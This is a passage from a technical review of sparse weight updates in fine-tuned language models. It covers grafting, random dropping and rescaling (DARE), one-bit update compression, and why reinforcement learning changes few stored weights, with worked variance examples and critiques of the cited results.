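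The table compares several ways of learning QNLI from 4,096 examples per class. LoRA trains pairs of thin matrices and adds their products to the model's existing matrices. Adapters are small layers added to the model. For both, density is the number of trained weights divided by the number of weights in the model.

| Method | Density | QNLI accuracy | QNLI ECE | MNLI accuracy | SNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
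| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 88.0 | 10.2 | 65.7 | 62.1 |
| Graft | 0.01% | 84.7 | 1.0 | 71.8 | 80.1 |
| Same region, retrained | 0.01% | 87.4 | 2.0 | 67.0 | 66.4 |
| Biases only | 0.1% | 87.8 | 8.1 | 60.5 | 57.4 |
| LoRA | 0.05% | 87.6 | 8.0 | 57.2 | 57.9 |
| Adapters | 0.05% | 88.0 | 9.8 | 60.6 | 62.7 |

The graft has the lowest accuracy on QNLI and the highest on both shifted tests, MNLI and SNLI. In Panigrahi and colleagues' results, it beats full fine-tuning by 6 points on MNLI and 18 on SNLI, although they describe the advantage as around 5%. The other methods' SNLI scores have standard deviations of up to 8 points across training sets, so the exact size of the graft's lead on SNLI is uncertain.

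Grafting also helped models trained on MPQA, which covers sentiment in news articles. Their accuracy rose from 74.2% to 83.7% on Yelp reviews and from 77.6% to 84.6% on SST-2 film reviews.

The advantage disappears for smaller distribution shifts. Models trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, another set of film reviews, score 81.5% with a graft, 81.2% with a retrained region and 81.3% with bias-only training. Panigrahi and colleagues found that full fine-tuning is already robust to this shift and to the shift from MNLI to SNLI.

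### Retraining the same region

Grafting tests the values a region took during full fine-tuning. To test whether the region can learn the skill alone, researchers can retrain it from its pretrained values with the rest of the network frozen. The retrained region scores about the same as the graft on SST-2 (92.2% against 92.4%) and AG News (91.2% against 91.1%), and higher on QNLI (87.4% against 84.7%) and QQP (78.1 against 76.3 in F1). This is expected because retraining can adjust the selected weights to the frozen weights they will be used with.

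That freedom may also explain the loss on shifted data. A retrained region has to lower the training loss by itself, so it may pick up any pattern that helps on QNLI, including patterns that do not hold in SNLI. In full fine-tuning, the weights outside the region can absorb some of those patterns, and grafting then discards them. Panigrahi and colleagues did not test this mechanism directly. However, the graft and the retrained model change the same weights and still differ by almost 14 points on SNLI, so the robustness must depend on the values of those weights and not only on which weights change.

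Retraining affects calibration less than it affects robustness to distribution shift. On QNLI, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 1.0 for the grafted model, 2.0 for the retrained model and 10.2 for the fully fine-tuned model. The graft's good calibration and its robustness therefore need separate explanations.

Freezing nearly all the weights is not enough to protect a model against distribution shift either. *SAFT* (2024) uses gradients to choose a subset of weights before training and freezes the rest, which is meant to preserve general knowledge. But bias-only training, which freezes 99.9% of the weights, does worse than full fine-tuning on both shifted tests.

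### A purer skill or a smaller update?

Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that the region holds a purer and more transferable form of the skill. They offer some evidence from how accuracy changed during training. They chose regions at the point where training and test accuracy began to diverge, then built grafts from every saved checkpoint. The grafts' accuracy rose along with the full model's but levelled off earlier, as it would if the region held what the model learns before it starts to overfit.

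Alternatively, any partial update may make the model less confident and keep it closer to the pretrained one. In the earlier two-weight example, grafting one weight lowers the model's confidence from 0.88 to 0.73 while every answer stays right, even though the grafted weight is no purer than the other. This drop worsens calibration in the example, because a model that is always right should be more confident, but it would improve the calibration of an overconfident model.

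Pulling weights back towards their pretrained values can improve calibration without any localization. In *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models*, He, Chen and Zhu (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI with a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights. Expected calibration error fell from 2.21 to 1.71 on SNLI and from 4.06 to 0.87 on MNLI, which tested the model under distribution shift. Accuracy also fell, from 91.9% to 91.1% on SNLI and from 79.9% to 78.4% on MNLI.

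Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged all the weights of a pretrained model with those of its instruction-tuned version. For Gemma-3-12B, the halfway model had an ECE of 26.6 and an accuracy of 44.0% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, compared with 53.3 and 39.8% for the instruction-tuned model. But its score on IFEval, which measures the instruction-following that the tuning was meant to teach, was 46.4%, down from 77.1%. Halving the whole update removed much of the new skill, while a good graft keeps most of it.

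A model with a small update can still be poorly calibrated. At 0.01% density on QNLI, the ECE is 34.5 for a graft of randomly chosen weights and 22.5 for a graft of the weights with the highest Fisher information. The random graft is almost identical to the pretrained model, which performs at chance on QNLI but assigns high probability to its answers. Moving a fine-tuned model closer to the pretrained one can improve calibration only while it keeps enough of what it learned in fine-tuning.

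Denser learned grafts score higher on the tasks but are less well calibrated. Averaged over SST-2, AG News, QNLI and QQP, expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 2.2 at 0.01% density to 3.6 at 1% and 8.6 for the full update, while the task score rises from 86.1 to 87.2 and then 88.2. Adding the last 99% of the weight changes therefore raises the score by one point and calibration error by five. Accuracy on shifted data also falls steadily as density rises.

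Methods that train few weights from the start do not show this benefit. At 0.05% density, LoRA has an average ECE of 7.3 on the same four tasks, compared with 2.7 for a graft. Panigrahi and colleagues conclude that the number of weights cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison has two weaknesses. They trained LoRA and the adapters with AdamW, but the grafts came from models trained with SGD. Training few weights can also change much of the network, because the product of LoRA's thin matrices can alter every entry of a large matrix. Results differ under other training conditions. In He, Chen and Zhu's experiments, LoRA reduced ECE from 2.21 to 1.28 on SNLI but raised it from 1.38 to 5.12 on SWAG, a test of commonsense reasoning.

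The most direct comparison is with WiSE-FT, which Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, introduced for image classifiers. It scales the whole update by one number:

$$\theta_{\text{pre}} + \alpha\,\tau, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

WiSE-FT keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of the fine-tuning change to every weight, whereas a graft keeps the full change to a few weights. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the accuracy of a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet rose from 86.2% to 86.8% on ImageNet and from 68.6% to 76.9% on average across five shifted versions of it. Stopping fine-tuning at various points and penalizing distance from the pretrained weights both did worse. A model can therefore become much more robust to shift without a method for selecting which weights to change.

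Panigrahi and colleagues compared grafting with WiSE-FT on language tasks. In transfer between natural language inference datasets, the best WiSE-FT model scored 80.5% on the original task and 79.6% on the shifted one, while the best graft scored 84.2% and 80.0%. The graft was equally robust to the shift and more accurate on the original task, which is the best evidence that selecting weights does more than shrink the update. On sentiment tasks, WiSE-FT did better than grafting, but interpolating between the graft and the pretrained model made the two methods roughly equal.

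A smaller update is probably enough to explain much of the gain in calibration, as long as it still contains the skill. It explains the gain in accuracy under distribution shift less well, because the distance penalty did not produce that gain and the retrained region lost most of it. Grafting beat WiSE-FT once and lost to it once, so the claim that grafting isolates a purer skill remains a hypothesis. A useful test would compare grafts with scaled-down full updates that have the same accuracy on the original task, across many pairs of datasets.

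### The argument from the number of weights

Panigrahi and colleagues also use sparse grafts to address the older question of why fine-tuning millions of weights on a few thousand examples works at all, since such a model could memorize its training set. On QNLI, the fully fine-tuned model scores 100% on the training examples and about 88% on new ones. With a graft of about 5,000 weights, the gap between the two scores is only about one point.

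Their theoretical argument counts the possible models. Suppose a region has $s$ weights, each weight can take $q$ values, and the search could return any of $R$ different regions. Then there are at most $R\,q^s$ possible models. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and there are $n$ training examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every one of these models satisfies

$$|\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}| \le \sqrt{\frac{s\log q + \log R + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

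With fewer weights, fewer models could fit the training set by luck. A small region may not contain a good solution, but the accuracy of the grafts suggests that this is a minor problem. The full result bounds how much worse the retrained model is than the best possible one. The bound is twice the square root, plus terms for the limits of the region and for rounding the weights. To extend it to the graft itself, Panigrahi and colleagues must also assume that the graft's training loss is close to the lowest its region allows.

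The formula gives no useful guarantee at the sizes in these experiments. With $s = 5{,}000$, 32-bit weights ($q = 2^{32}$) and 8,192 QNLI training examples, twice the square root is about 7.4, even if $R = 1$ and the $\delta$ term is ignored. A loss between 0 and 1 can never be off by more than 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. If each weight could take only two values, the bound would still be 1.3. With 32-bit weights, it would drop below 1 only for regions of about 92 weights or fewer.

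The choice of region adds to the problem, because the search uses the training data. In the worst case, $\log R$ is nearly as large as $s \log q$. Panigrahi and colleagues expect it to be much smaller, since different training sets for the same task produce regions that overlap heavily. Their argument is therefore supported by the one-point gap they measured, not by the bound. The bound also applies only to new examples from the same source as the training data. It is identical for the graft and the retrained region, which have the same number of weights, so it cannot explain why one scores 80.1% on SNLI and the other 66.4%.

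## Discarding most of a weight update at random

The masks described so far were based on criteria such as how far each weight had moved or how strongly the loss depended on it. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead discarded 90% of the weight update at random in models fine-tuned for mathematics, code or following instructions. Most of the models still worked almost as well as before. This seems to conflict with the RoBERTa results, where grafting a random 1% of the weights left accuracy on QNLI at chance. Part of the explanation is that Yu and colleagues also enlarged the entries they kept.

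### Drop and rescale

Their method, DARE (for "drop and rescale"), sets each entry of the update to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the remaining entries by $1/(1-p)$. At $p = 0.9$, about one entry in ten remains, at ten times its original size. The method needs no data or training. The density is $1-p$, but the result is not a grafted model, because rescaling makes the updated weights differ from those in the fine-tuned model.

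To see why this can work, take a single output of a single layer. Let $x_j$ be the inputs and $\tau_j$ the update to the weight on input $j$. Each weight change contributes $c_j = \tau_j x_j$, so for a given input vector the update shifts the output by $S = \sum_j c_j$. After DARE the shift is

$$\hat{S} = \sum_j \frac{m_j\, c_j}{1-p},$$

where $m_j$ is 1 with probability $1-p$ and 0 otherwise. The average of $m_j$ is $1-p$, which cancels the denominator, so the expected shift is still $S$. The variance of $m_j$ is $p(1-p)$. Dividing by $(1-p)^2$ gives each term a variance of $\frac{p}{1-p}c_j^2$, and because the draws are independent, the variances add:

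$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{S}] = S, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat{S}) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2.$$

Suppose an output has 4,096 inputs and each weight change contributes 0.001, for a total shift of 4.096. At $p = 0.9$ the variance is $9 \times 0.004096$, so the noise (the standard deviation) is about 0.19, or 5% of the shift. At $p = 0.99$ the noise is about 0.64, or 16%. The table compares this case with two less favourable ones.

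| Contributions to one output | Shift | Noise at p = 0.9 | Noise at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 of +0.001 | 4.096 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| 2,098 of +0.001 and 1,998 of −0.001 | 0.100 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| One of +4.096, the rest zero | 4.096 | 12.3 | 40.8 |

When the contributions have mixed signs, they mostly cancel, but the noise from random dropping depends on their squares, which don't cancel, so the noise is larger than the shift. When a single weight produces the whole effect, DARE usually deletes it and occasionally multiplies it by ten or a hundred. Random dropping is therefore safe only when an update's effect is the sum of many small contributions that mostly have the same sign.

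Yu and colleagues proved that the average is unchanged but did not analyse the variance. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, pointed out that a good average does not guarantee a small error when a model is pruned only once. They derived a bound on the error of a single draw, which for drop rates above one half is about 2.7 standard deviations with 95% probability.

Without rescaling, the average shift shrinks to $(1-p)S$, which is a tenth of its original size when $p = 0.9$. Yu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the internal vectors of WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model, before and after dropping. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way. With rescaling, it stayed above 0.95 in every layer at $p = 0.9$, but without rescaling it fell to about 0.85 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.68 at $p = 0.9$.

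### How much the models tolerate

Yu and colleagues tried drop rates from 10% to 90% in steps of ten, and also 99%. They tested the Wizard series of generative models, which have 7 to 70 billion weights and include separate models for instructions, mathematics and Python code. They also fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on eight language-understanding tasks. Most of these models lost little performance at 90%. At 99%, WizardMath-70B still did well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, but the versions with 7 and 13 billion weights failed.

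Yu and colleagues conclude that larger models tolerate higher drop rates. The variance formula partly supports this, since a wider layer adds up more contributions. But for equal contributions of the same sign, doubling the width from 4,096 to 8,192 only lowers the noise from 16% of the shift to 11%, so width can't be the only reason. WizardLM-70B, the largest instruction-following model, is also an exception. It did much worse on AlpacaEval, which scores open-ended answers, when 90% of its update was dropped. Yu and colleagues suggest that following instructions draws on more of the update, and that the update's entries depend more on each other.

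DARE also beat keeping the largest entries of the update in most comparisons, and by more at higher drop rates. Rescaling does not help the second method. Dropping the smallest 70% of entries in a 7-billion-weight model's update and multiplying the rest by 3.3 took its GSM8K score from 46.7% to 0.4%. The largest entries probably already account for more than their proportional share of the shift, so enlarging them that much makes the shift too large.

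Yu and colleagues also tried dropping the fine-tuned weights themselves instead of the update. Dropping 10% of them cut WizardMath-13B's score on GSM8K from 64.2% to 0.4%, and they infer that fine-tuning unlocks abilities the model already had from pretraining. The inference is weak because the weights are far larger than the changes to them, so the variance formula predicts much more noise from dropping the weights, regardless of what fine-tuning added.

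### Where random dropping breaks down

Deng and colleagues examined extreme drop rates more closely. The table gives some of their scores. For the last column, they replaced the factor $1/(1-p)$ with a smaller one, $1/q$, which they chose using labelled validation data.

| Model and test | Full update | DARE, p = 0.95 | DARE, p = 0.99 | Smaller factor, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-7B, GSM8K | 65.5 | 58.2 | 0.0 | 34.9 |
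| WizardMath-7B, GSM8K | 54.9 | 47.1 | 0.0 | 35.6 |
| Abel-7B, GSM8K | 58.3 | 37.3 | 0.0 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2-0.5B (MetaMath data), GSM8K | 42.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 90.3 | n/a | 51.0 | 85.6 |

A smaller scaling factor reduces noise but also shrinks the average shift. For SST-2 the output changed least at $q \approx 0.033$, which scales the surviving entries up about 30-fold instead of 100-fold, so the pruned model kept, on average, only 30% of the original update. The good score on SST-2 is therefore evidence both that the update is redundant and that the task doesn't need it at full strength. On GSM8K the same adjustment recovers at most about two thirds of the full score.

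The size of the update matters as much as the drop rate. WizardCoder-Python-13B was fine-tuned from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 further trained on 500 billion tokens of code-related data. When Yu and colleagues measured its update from Llama 2, the entries were often larger than 0.01, compared with less than 0.0002 when measured from Code Llama. Dropping 10% of the larger update took the HumanEval score from 63.4% to zero. They recommend DARE only when most entries are below about 0.002. Deng and colleagues found the same weakness in MetaMath-llema-7B, whose training included a large mathematical corpus. It scored 64.5% on GSM8K with its full update, 51.0% after DARE dropped 10% and zero after it dropped 30%. When they instead dropped half of the update but kept the entries with the largest product of size and typical input, the model still scored 54.5%.

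A fixed limit on entry size ignores the signs, which decide whether contributions add up or cancel. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, accounts for them by comparing the real update with a copy whose signs are random. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of the KL divergences that the two produce, for small changes. The damage from DARE, as a share of the update's own KL divergence, should then be about

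$$\frac{p}{(1-p)\,\rho}.$$

In the one-output example, the analogous ratio is $S^2/\sum_j c_j^2$. It is 4,096 when all the contributions agree, about 2.4 when they nearly cancel and exactly 1 when only one weight contributes. Shiromani tested the prediction on six released updates and found it accurate to within a factor of about two wherever the predicted damage was below one half. A reinforcement-learning update to OLMo-2-1B with $\rho = 474$ lost 0.2%, 2% and 22% at drop rates of 50%, 90% and 99%. The update behind Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with $\rho = 18$, lost 5% at a drop rate of 50% and 53% at 90%. Updates from supervised fine-tuning with $\rho$ below about 6 had already failed at 90%. KL divergence is a stricter measure than accuracy.

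An update's redundancy also depends on how the model was trained. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights, which discourages large individual changes. After DARE dropped 99% of the update, the model scored 88.2% on SST-2, compared with 51.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. To prepare models for keeping only the largest entries instead, they penalized absolute distance, which gave 83.1% at the same drop rate. Panigrahi and colleagues had also used an absolute-distance penalty to get sparse grafts when training with AdamW. A developer can therefore choose a penalty that makes the update more robust to either random dropping or the removal of its smallest entries.

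### Flipped signs and one-bit updates

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024) generalized DARE in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*. They multiplied a random share $p$ of the entries by any number $k$ and the others by $(1-kp)/(1-p)$, which again leaves the average unchanged. DARE, which drops the chosen entries, is the case $k = 0$. A negative $k$ reverses the sign of the chosen entries, so those weights move in the opposite direction to fine-tuning.

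Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 models with 7 to 8 billion weights and on an image classifier, with eight tests for each. At moderate settings, flipping signs left performance close to the original model's. They argue that this challenges the common view that the signs of an update are critical, and that the collective behaviour of the entries matters more than the direction of any one of them.

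The result is less strange once one works out the noise, which the same steps as before put at

$$(1-k)^2\,\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2.$$

Reversing one entry in ten ($k=-1$, $p=0.1$) and multiplying the rest by 1.22 gives a factor of 0.44 in front of the sum, compared with 9 for DARE at a drop rate of 90%. A model that tolerates losing nine tenths of its update should therefore be barely affected by reversing a tenth of it, as long as the other entries make up the difference. If every sign is random, no entries are left to make up the difference, and the average shift is zero. Shiromani cites an anonymous 2026 submission which found that randomizing the signs of an edit to a model's behaviour removed the edit's effect.

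Tang and colleagues also showed that accuracy depends heavily on the choice of entries being random with respect to the loss. They first multiplied every negative entry of the update by $k$ and rescaled the positive ones. GSM8K accuracy stayed between 74% and 76% for $k$ from 0.5 to 1.5. They then grouped the entries by the sign of the update times the gradient, $\tau_i g_i$, a product the mask searches also rely on. Accuracy fell to 26.8% with $k = 0.9$, which changed the chosen entries by only 10%, and to 0.15% with $k = 1.1$.

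They explain DARE with a first-order estimate of the change in loss, in which the effects of random edits average out to zero but those of edits that follow the gradient do not. For $k = 1.1$, however, that estimate predicts a lower loss, because the edit strengthens the entries that were reducing the loss and weakens the ones that were raising it. Accuracy collapsed instead, so a first-order estimate is evidently too crude when so many small changes all follow the gradient. This is one reason to prefer Shiromani's second-order version.

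Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, kept all the signs and discarded the sizes. For each matrix in the transformer layers they replaced the update by

$$\hat{\tau}_{ij} = \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\tau_{ij}), \qquad \alpha = \text{the average of } |\tau_{ij}|,$$

so that every entry takes one bit and all of them move by the same distance. They then adjusted the scales $\alpha$, one number per matrix, on 800 short pieces of internet text until the outputs matched those of the fine-tuned model. The method worked on 17 fine-tuned models with up to 70 billion weights.

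On TruthfulQA, Llama 2-7B Chat scores 45.3%, its one-bit version 45.0% and the pretrained model 39.0%, so one bit per entry keeps 94% of the gain from fine-tuning. On GSM8K the scores are 22.7%, 20.2% and 13.6%, so it keeps 73%. Before the scales were adjusted, it kept about a third of the gain on TruthfulQA and about half on GSM8K. Tang and colleagues later kept the signs but drew the sizes of the changes at random around the correct average, which worked about as well as using a single size. A model can therefore lose most of the pattern of large and small changes, which many masks use to choose their regions, and still keep most of the skill, provided that all the weights still change.

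Later work on compression combines these methods. *BitDelta* stores an update in about a sixteenth of the space. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (2025) reports compressing the update in a 7-billion-weight model 80 times by dropping 95% of it and storing the rest in 4 bits per entry instead of 16. Dropping 97% from a 13-billion-weight model gave a compression of 133 times. In both cases, average scores over three tasks were slightly above those of the fine-tuned models (45.6 against 45.4, and 52.1 against 50.9). Li, Song and colleagues (2026) warn in *D-QRELO* that existing methods fail on models fine-tuned with large datasets, because more data makes the update larger and less regular. They store a one-bit version of the update and add a low-rank correction for what it misses. Their finding is consistent with DARE's failures on large updates, and it suggests that the early results showed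 redundancy partly because those models had been only lightly fine-tuned.

### How an update can be both redundant and localized

The results from DARE and learned masks are compatible, though they seem to support opposite pictures of whether an update's effect is spread widely or concentrated. DARE can discard nine tenths of an update at random because a typical random subset works once its entries are enlarged, but some entries could still matter much more than others. Learned masks show that a good small subset exists, since 0.01% of the weights restores the skill, without measuring how much the remaining entries could do.

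A small example satisfies both. Suppose a model changes its answer when some output shifts by more than 1.5. Fine-tuning makes 40 large contributions of 0.05, totaling 2.0, and 4,056 small ones of 0.0005, totaling about 2.03.

- Grafting only the 40 large entries, 1% of the total, gives a shift of 2.0, and the answer changes.
- Grafting only the 4,056 small ones gives 2.03, and the answer changes too.
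- Grafting a random 1% gives an average of 0.04, and the answer stays as it was.
- DARE at 90% preserves the average of about 4.03. Even if it happens to drop all 40 large entries, the enlarged small ones still contribute about 2.03, with noise of about 0.1.

In this example, the 40 entries returned by a mask search would be sufficient, and DARE could still discard most of the update without losing the skill. Random grafts would also fail here, as they did on QNLI. Panigrahi and colleagues copied the surviving values without enlarging them, so a random 1% of the update produced about 1% of the shift.

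Enlarging the surviving entries can't make random selection work at the densities of the smallest learned masks. At a density of 0.01%, DARE would multiply each surviving entry by 10,000. Even with the 4,096 equal contributions of the first example, the noise would be 6.4, larger than the shift of 4.1.

Liao and colleagues found that the improvement from fine-tuning CLIP models was spread widely but unevenly across the weight update. They kept a random sixth of the update's entries in the main weight matrices of each fine-tuned layer, without rescaling them, and recovered between 26% and 61% of the improvement in loss, depending on the dataset and model. Ten random subsets gave almost identical results, all within about 0.2 points of their average. When they instead kept the same number of entries from one chosen part of the attention mechanism, they recovered 48% to 82%, more than with random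 entries in every case.

It is less clear what the expendable entries were doing. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) cites both DARE and the 0.01% grafts to support treating an update as a small structured signal plus something like random noise. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) argues that most entries cancel interference between features on the training data, and only a few establish the new association between a feature and an output. Either account would explain why a small region is enough. DARE is poor evidence for both, because it preserves the average effect of every part of the update, useful or not. If it had removed the noise or the interference cancellation and left the signal, the internal vectors of WizardMath-7B should have moved away from those of the original fine-tuned model, but they stayed very close.

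Tang and colleagues, by contrast, say it is likely futile to infer a model's behaviour from changes in a few weights. Their random edits support this for weights chosen without regard to the loss. Their gradient-based edits are evidence against it as a general rule, because the result was either 76% or almost nothing depending on which entries were chosen.

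## Why reinforcement learning appears to change few weights

Reinforcement learning seems to produce weight updates that are already sparse, before any of the masking or random dropping described so far. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights had kept their values. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. They concluded that reinforcement learning trains a small subnetwork and barely changes the rest of the model. Later researchers confirmed this difference, but they also found that almost every weight changes during reinforcement learning. Most of the changes are too small to show up in the 16-bit format that developers use to store and run the models.

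### Counting unchanged weights

The comparison covers ten models and seven training algorithms. Some, such as GRPO, sample several answers to each prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average. Others, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), learn from existing pairs of a better and a worse answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, went through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning with no supervised fine-tuning first, yet 86.0% of its weights still had their pretrained values. The changed weights are spread across the layers, with a similar share in nearly every matrix, and the updates have almost full rank. The layer normalization weights hardly change.

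All of these models store their weights in bfloat16, and Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if its stored values before and after training differed by no more than $10^{-5}$. This tolerance greatly affects the results for some models. Eurus-7B-KTO, the source of the 96.0% figure, has only 71.8% of its weights unchanged at a tolerance of $10^{-8}$, so about six in seven of its changed weights moved by $10^{-5}$ or less. Across the twelve models that the team recounted at the stricter tolerance, the share of unchanged weights ranges from 50.4% to 87.6%.

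*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why a fixed tolerance is a poor test of whether a weight changed. Bfloat16 values lie closer together near zero, so 0.000001 and 0.000002 count as equal under the tolerance even though they are more than 100 storable values apart. Zhu and colleagues instead counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored bits were identical before and after training. By that count, 36.3% to 91.7% of weights stayed the same in reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% in supervised fine-tuning.

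The two lowest unchanged shares for reinforcement learning, 36.3% and 38.4%, come from long training runs on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Mukherjee and colleagues saw the unchanged share level off near 80% in one run and conjectured that further training would matter less and less. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports that updates become denser as training continues. A figure such as "5% to 30% of the weights" therefore describes how much had changed when particular runs stopped.

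### Training only the changed weights

Mukherjee and colleagues also retrained the starting model with the same data and settings, but set the gradient to zero for every weight the first run had left unchanged. They did this for DPO and PRIME, a method that rewards intermediate steps as well as final answers. The restricted DPO model averaged 41.9% on five tests of reasoning and knowledge, compared with 40.3% for the fully trained one. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the restricted PRIME model scored 72.2% and the fully trained one 69.8%.

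They also report that the restricted and full runs ended at nearly the same weights. With a tolerance of $10^{-5}$, 94.0% of the weights agree for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and with a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ all of them do. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the weights outside the region keep their starting values in both runs and so agree automatically. If these runs were as sparse as the published DPO and PRIME models, such weights make up 81% of the total for DPO and 77% for PRIME, which means that about a third of the weights DPO trained and two fifths of those PRIME trained differed by more than $10^{-5}$. The wider tolerance is also very loose. At the learning rate in these runs, $5 \times 10^{-7}$, a typical weight would have to take about 200 full steps in one direction to move by $10^{-4}$.

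The accuracy results are more informative because they show that training only the changed weights is enough to learn the skill. Other weights might also be able to learn it, so later researchers also trained subsets of weights chosen at random or by Fisher information.

### Text the model already finds likely

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to the training text. In on-policy training, a model learns from answers it has just written, which already have a high probability under the model. A demonstration written by a person or another model may have a very low probability, and learning to imitate it may require larger changes to the weights.

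In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B received ordinary supervised fine-tuning on its own answers, with the bad ones filtered out, to separate the effect of the text's source from that of the kind of training. This left 91.2% of the weights unchanged. DPO, by contrast, left only about 7% unchanged when the text was unlike the model's own, but 81.4% in a Tulu model that had first gone through supervised fine-tuning on similar data. Penalizing drift from a reference model made almost no difference. GRPO left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

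On-policy distillation gives further support. In this method, a student model writes the text and a stronger teacher model provides feedback on each token, which is far more detailed than a single reward for the whole answer. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) still reports sparse updates, so scarce feedback can't be the cause. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) reports the same for nine families of teachers and students. In each family, some version that used feedback on only 0.01% to 0.1% of the tokens changed about 10% of the weights and did at least as well as ordinary distillation.

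However, the evidence does not isolate the effect of the text. Several of the comparisons use models from different developers, who may also have chosen different learning rates and lengths of training. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources for fully controlled experiments. Leaving the learning rate uncontrolled is an especially important limitation, because the rate largely determines which changes are big enough to store.

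### Steps too small to store

In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained five models from three families with GRPO at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$. At each step, about 99% of the gradients were nonzero, but about 99% of the weights kept the same bfloat16 value.

A bfloat16 number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and seven for the digits that follow the leading one. Seven bits allow 128 values between one power of two and the next. For a weight with $2^e \le |w| < 2^{e+1}$, neighbouring values are therefore $2^{e-7}$ apart. A weight that starts exactly on a storable value has to move half that distance before it rounds to the next one:

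$$2^{e-8}, \quad \text{which lies between } |w|/512 \text{ and } |w|/256.$$

Miahi and Belilovsky use $|w|/256$ as a rule of thumb. Larger weights have to move further before anything visible happens.

The size of each step depends on the optimizer. Adam, the method on which AdamW builds, keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square. Leaving out a tiny constant, it changes the weight by

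$$\Delta w = -\eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the gradient is constant, the ratio $m/\sqrt{v}$ has size 1 and the weight moves by $\eta$ at each step, however small the gradient is. Miahi and Belilovsky prove that the ratio can never exceed 10 with the most common default settings, or about 1.4 with the settings that many developers of language models prefer. They expect it to stay near or below 1 in ordinary training. The number of steps in one direction before a weight visibly changes is then about $|w|/(256\,\eta)$.

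| Size of weight | Movement needed, by the rule | Steps at η = 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Steps at η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.000002 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.00004 | 13 | 78 |
| 0.02 | 0.00008 | 26 | 156 |
| 1 | 0.0039 | 1,300 | 7,800 |

These are estimates. The exact spacing around 0.02, for example, gives about 20 steps instead of 26.

At the higher learning rate, a single step should visibly change only weights smaller than about 0.0008. In the five models, 94.8% to 97.6% of the weights are larger than that, so weight size alone predicts most of the sparsity. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the rest partly to gradients that keep changing sign, which makes the steps cancel.

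Training programs usually keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, called the master weights, and round it to bfloat16 whenever the model runs. Small steps can therefore accumulate in the master weights until the rounded value changes. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two copies in a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. From one update to the next, only 0.54% of the 32-bit weights stayed the same, compared with 99.4% of the bfloat16 weights. Rounding to FP16, which has three more bits of precision than bfloat16, left 97.6% unchanged, and rounding to the coarser FP8 left 99.9% unchanged. Each comparison used the same kind of GRPO run, so the sparsity arises when the program rounds the weights.

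Hu and colleagues found that each update left at least 98% of bfloat16 weights unchanged in models with 8 to 671 billion weights. The same weights tended to change repeatedly. By the tenth update, nearly three quarters of the weights that changed had changed before. The researchers describe these recurring weights as a persistent "hot" subspace. Rounding alone should produce some of this repetition, because the smallest weights round to a new value most easily at every update.

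About 1% of weights change visibly at each step, but smaller movements accumulate over a full run, so 10% or 60% can have changed by the end. Zhu and colleagues found that the sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky, like Zhu and colleagues, cite a study by Shenfeld and colleagues in which training entirely in 32 bits eliminated the sparsity.

Developers use bfloat16 for both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, so rounding can't be the whole reason the two differ. Another reason is that developers usually set lower learning rates for reinforcement learning, because it becomes unstable at high ones. Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs became unstable at learning rates above roughly $5 \times 10^{-6}$.

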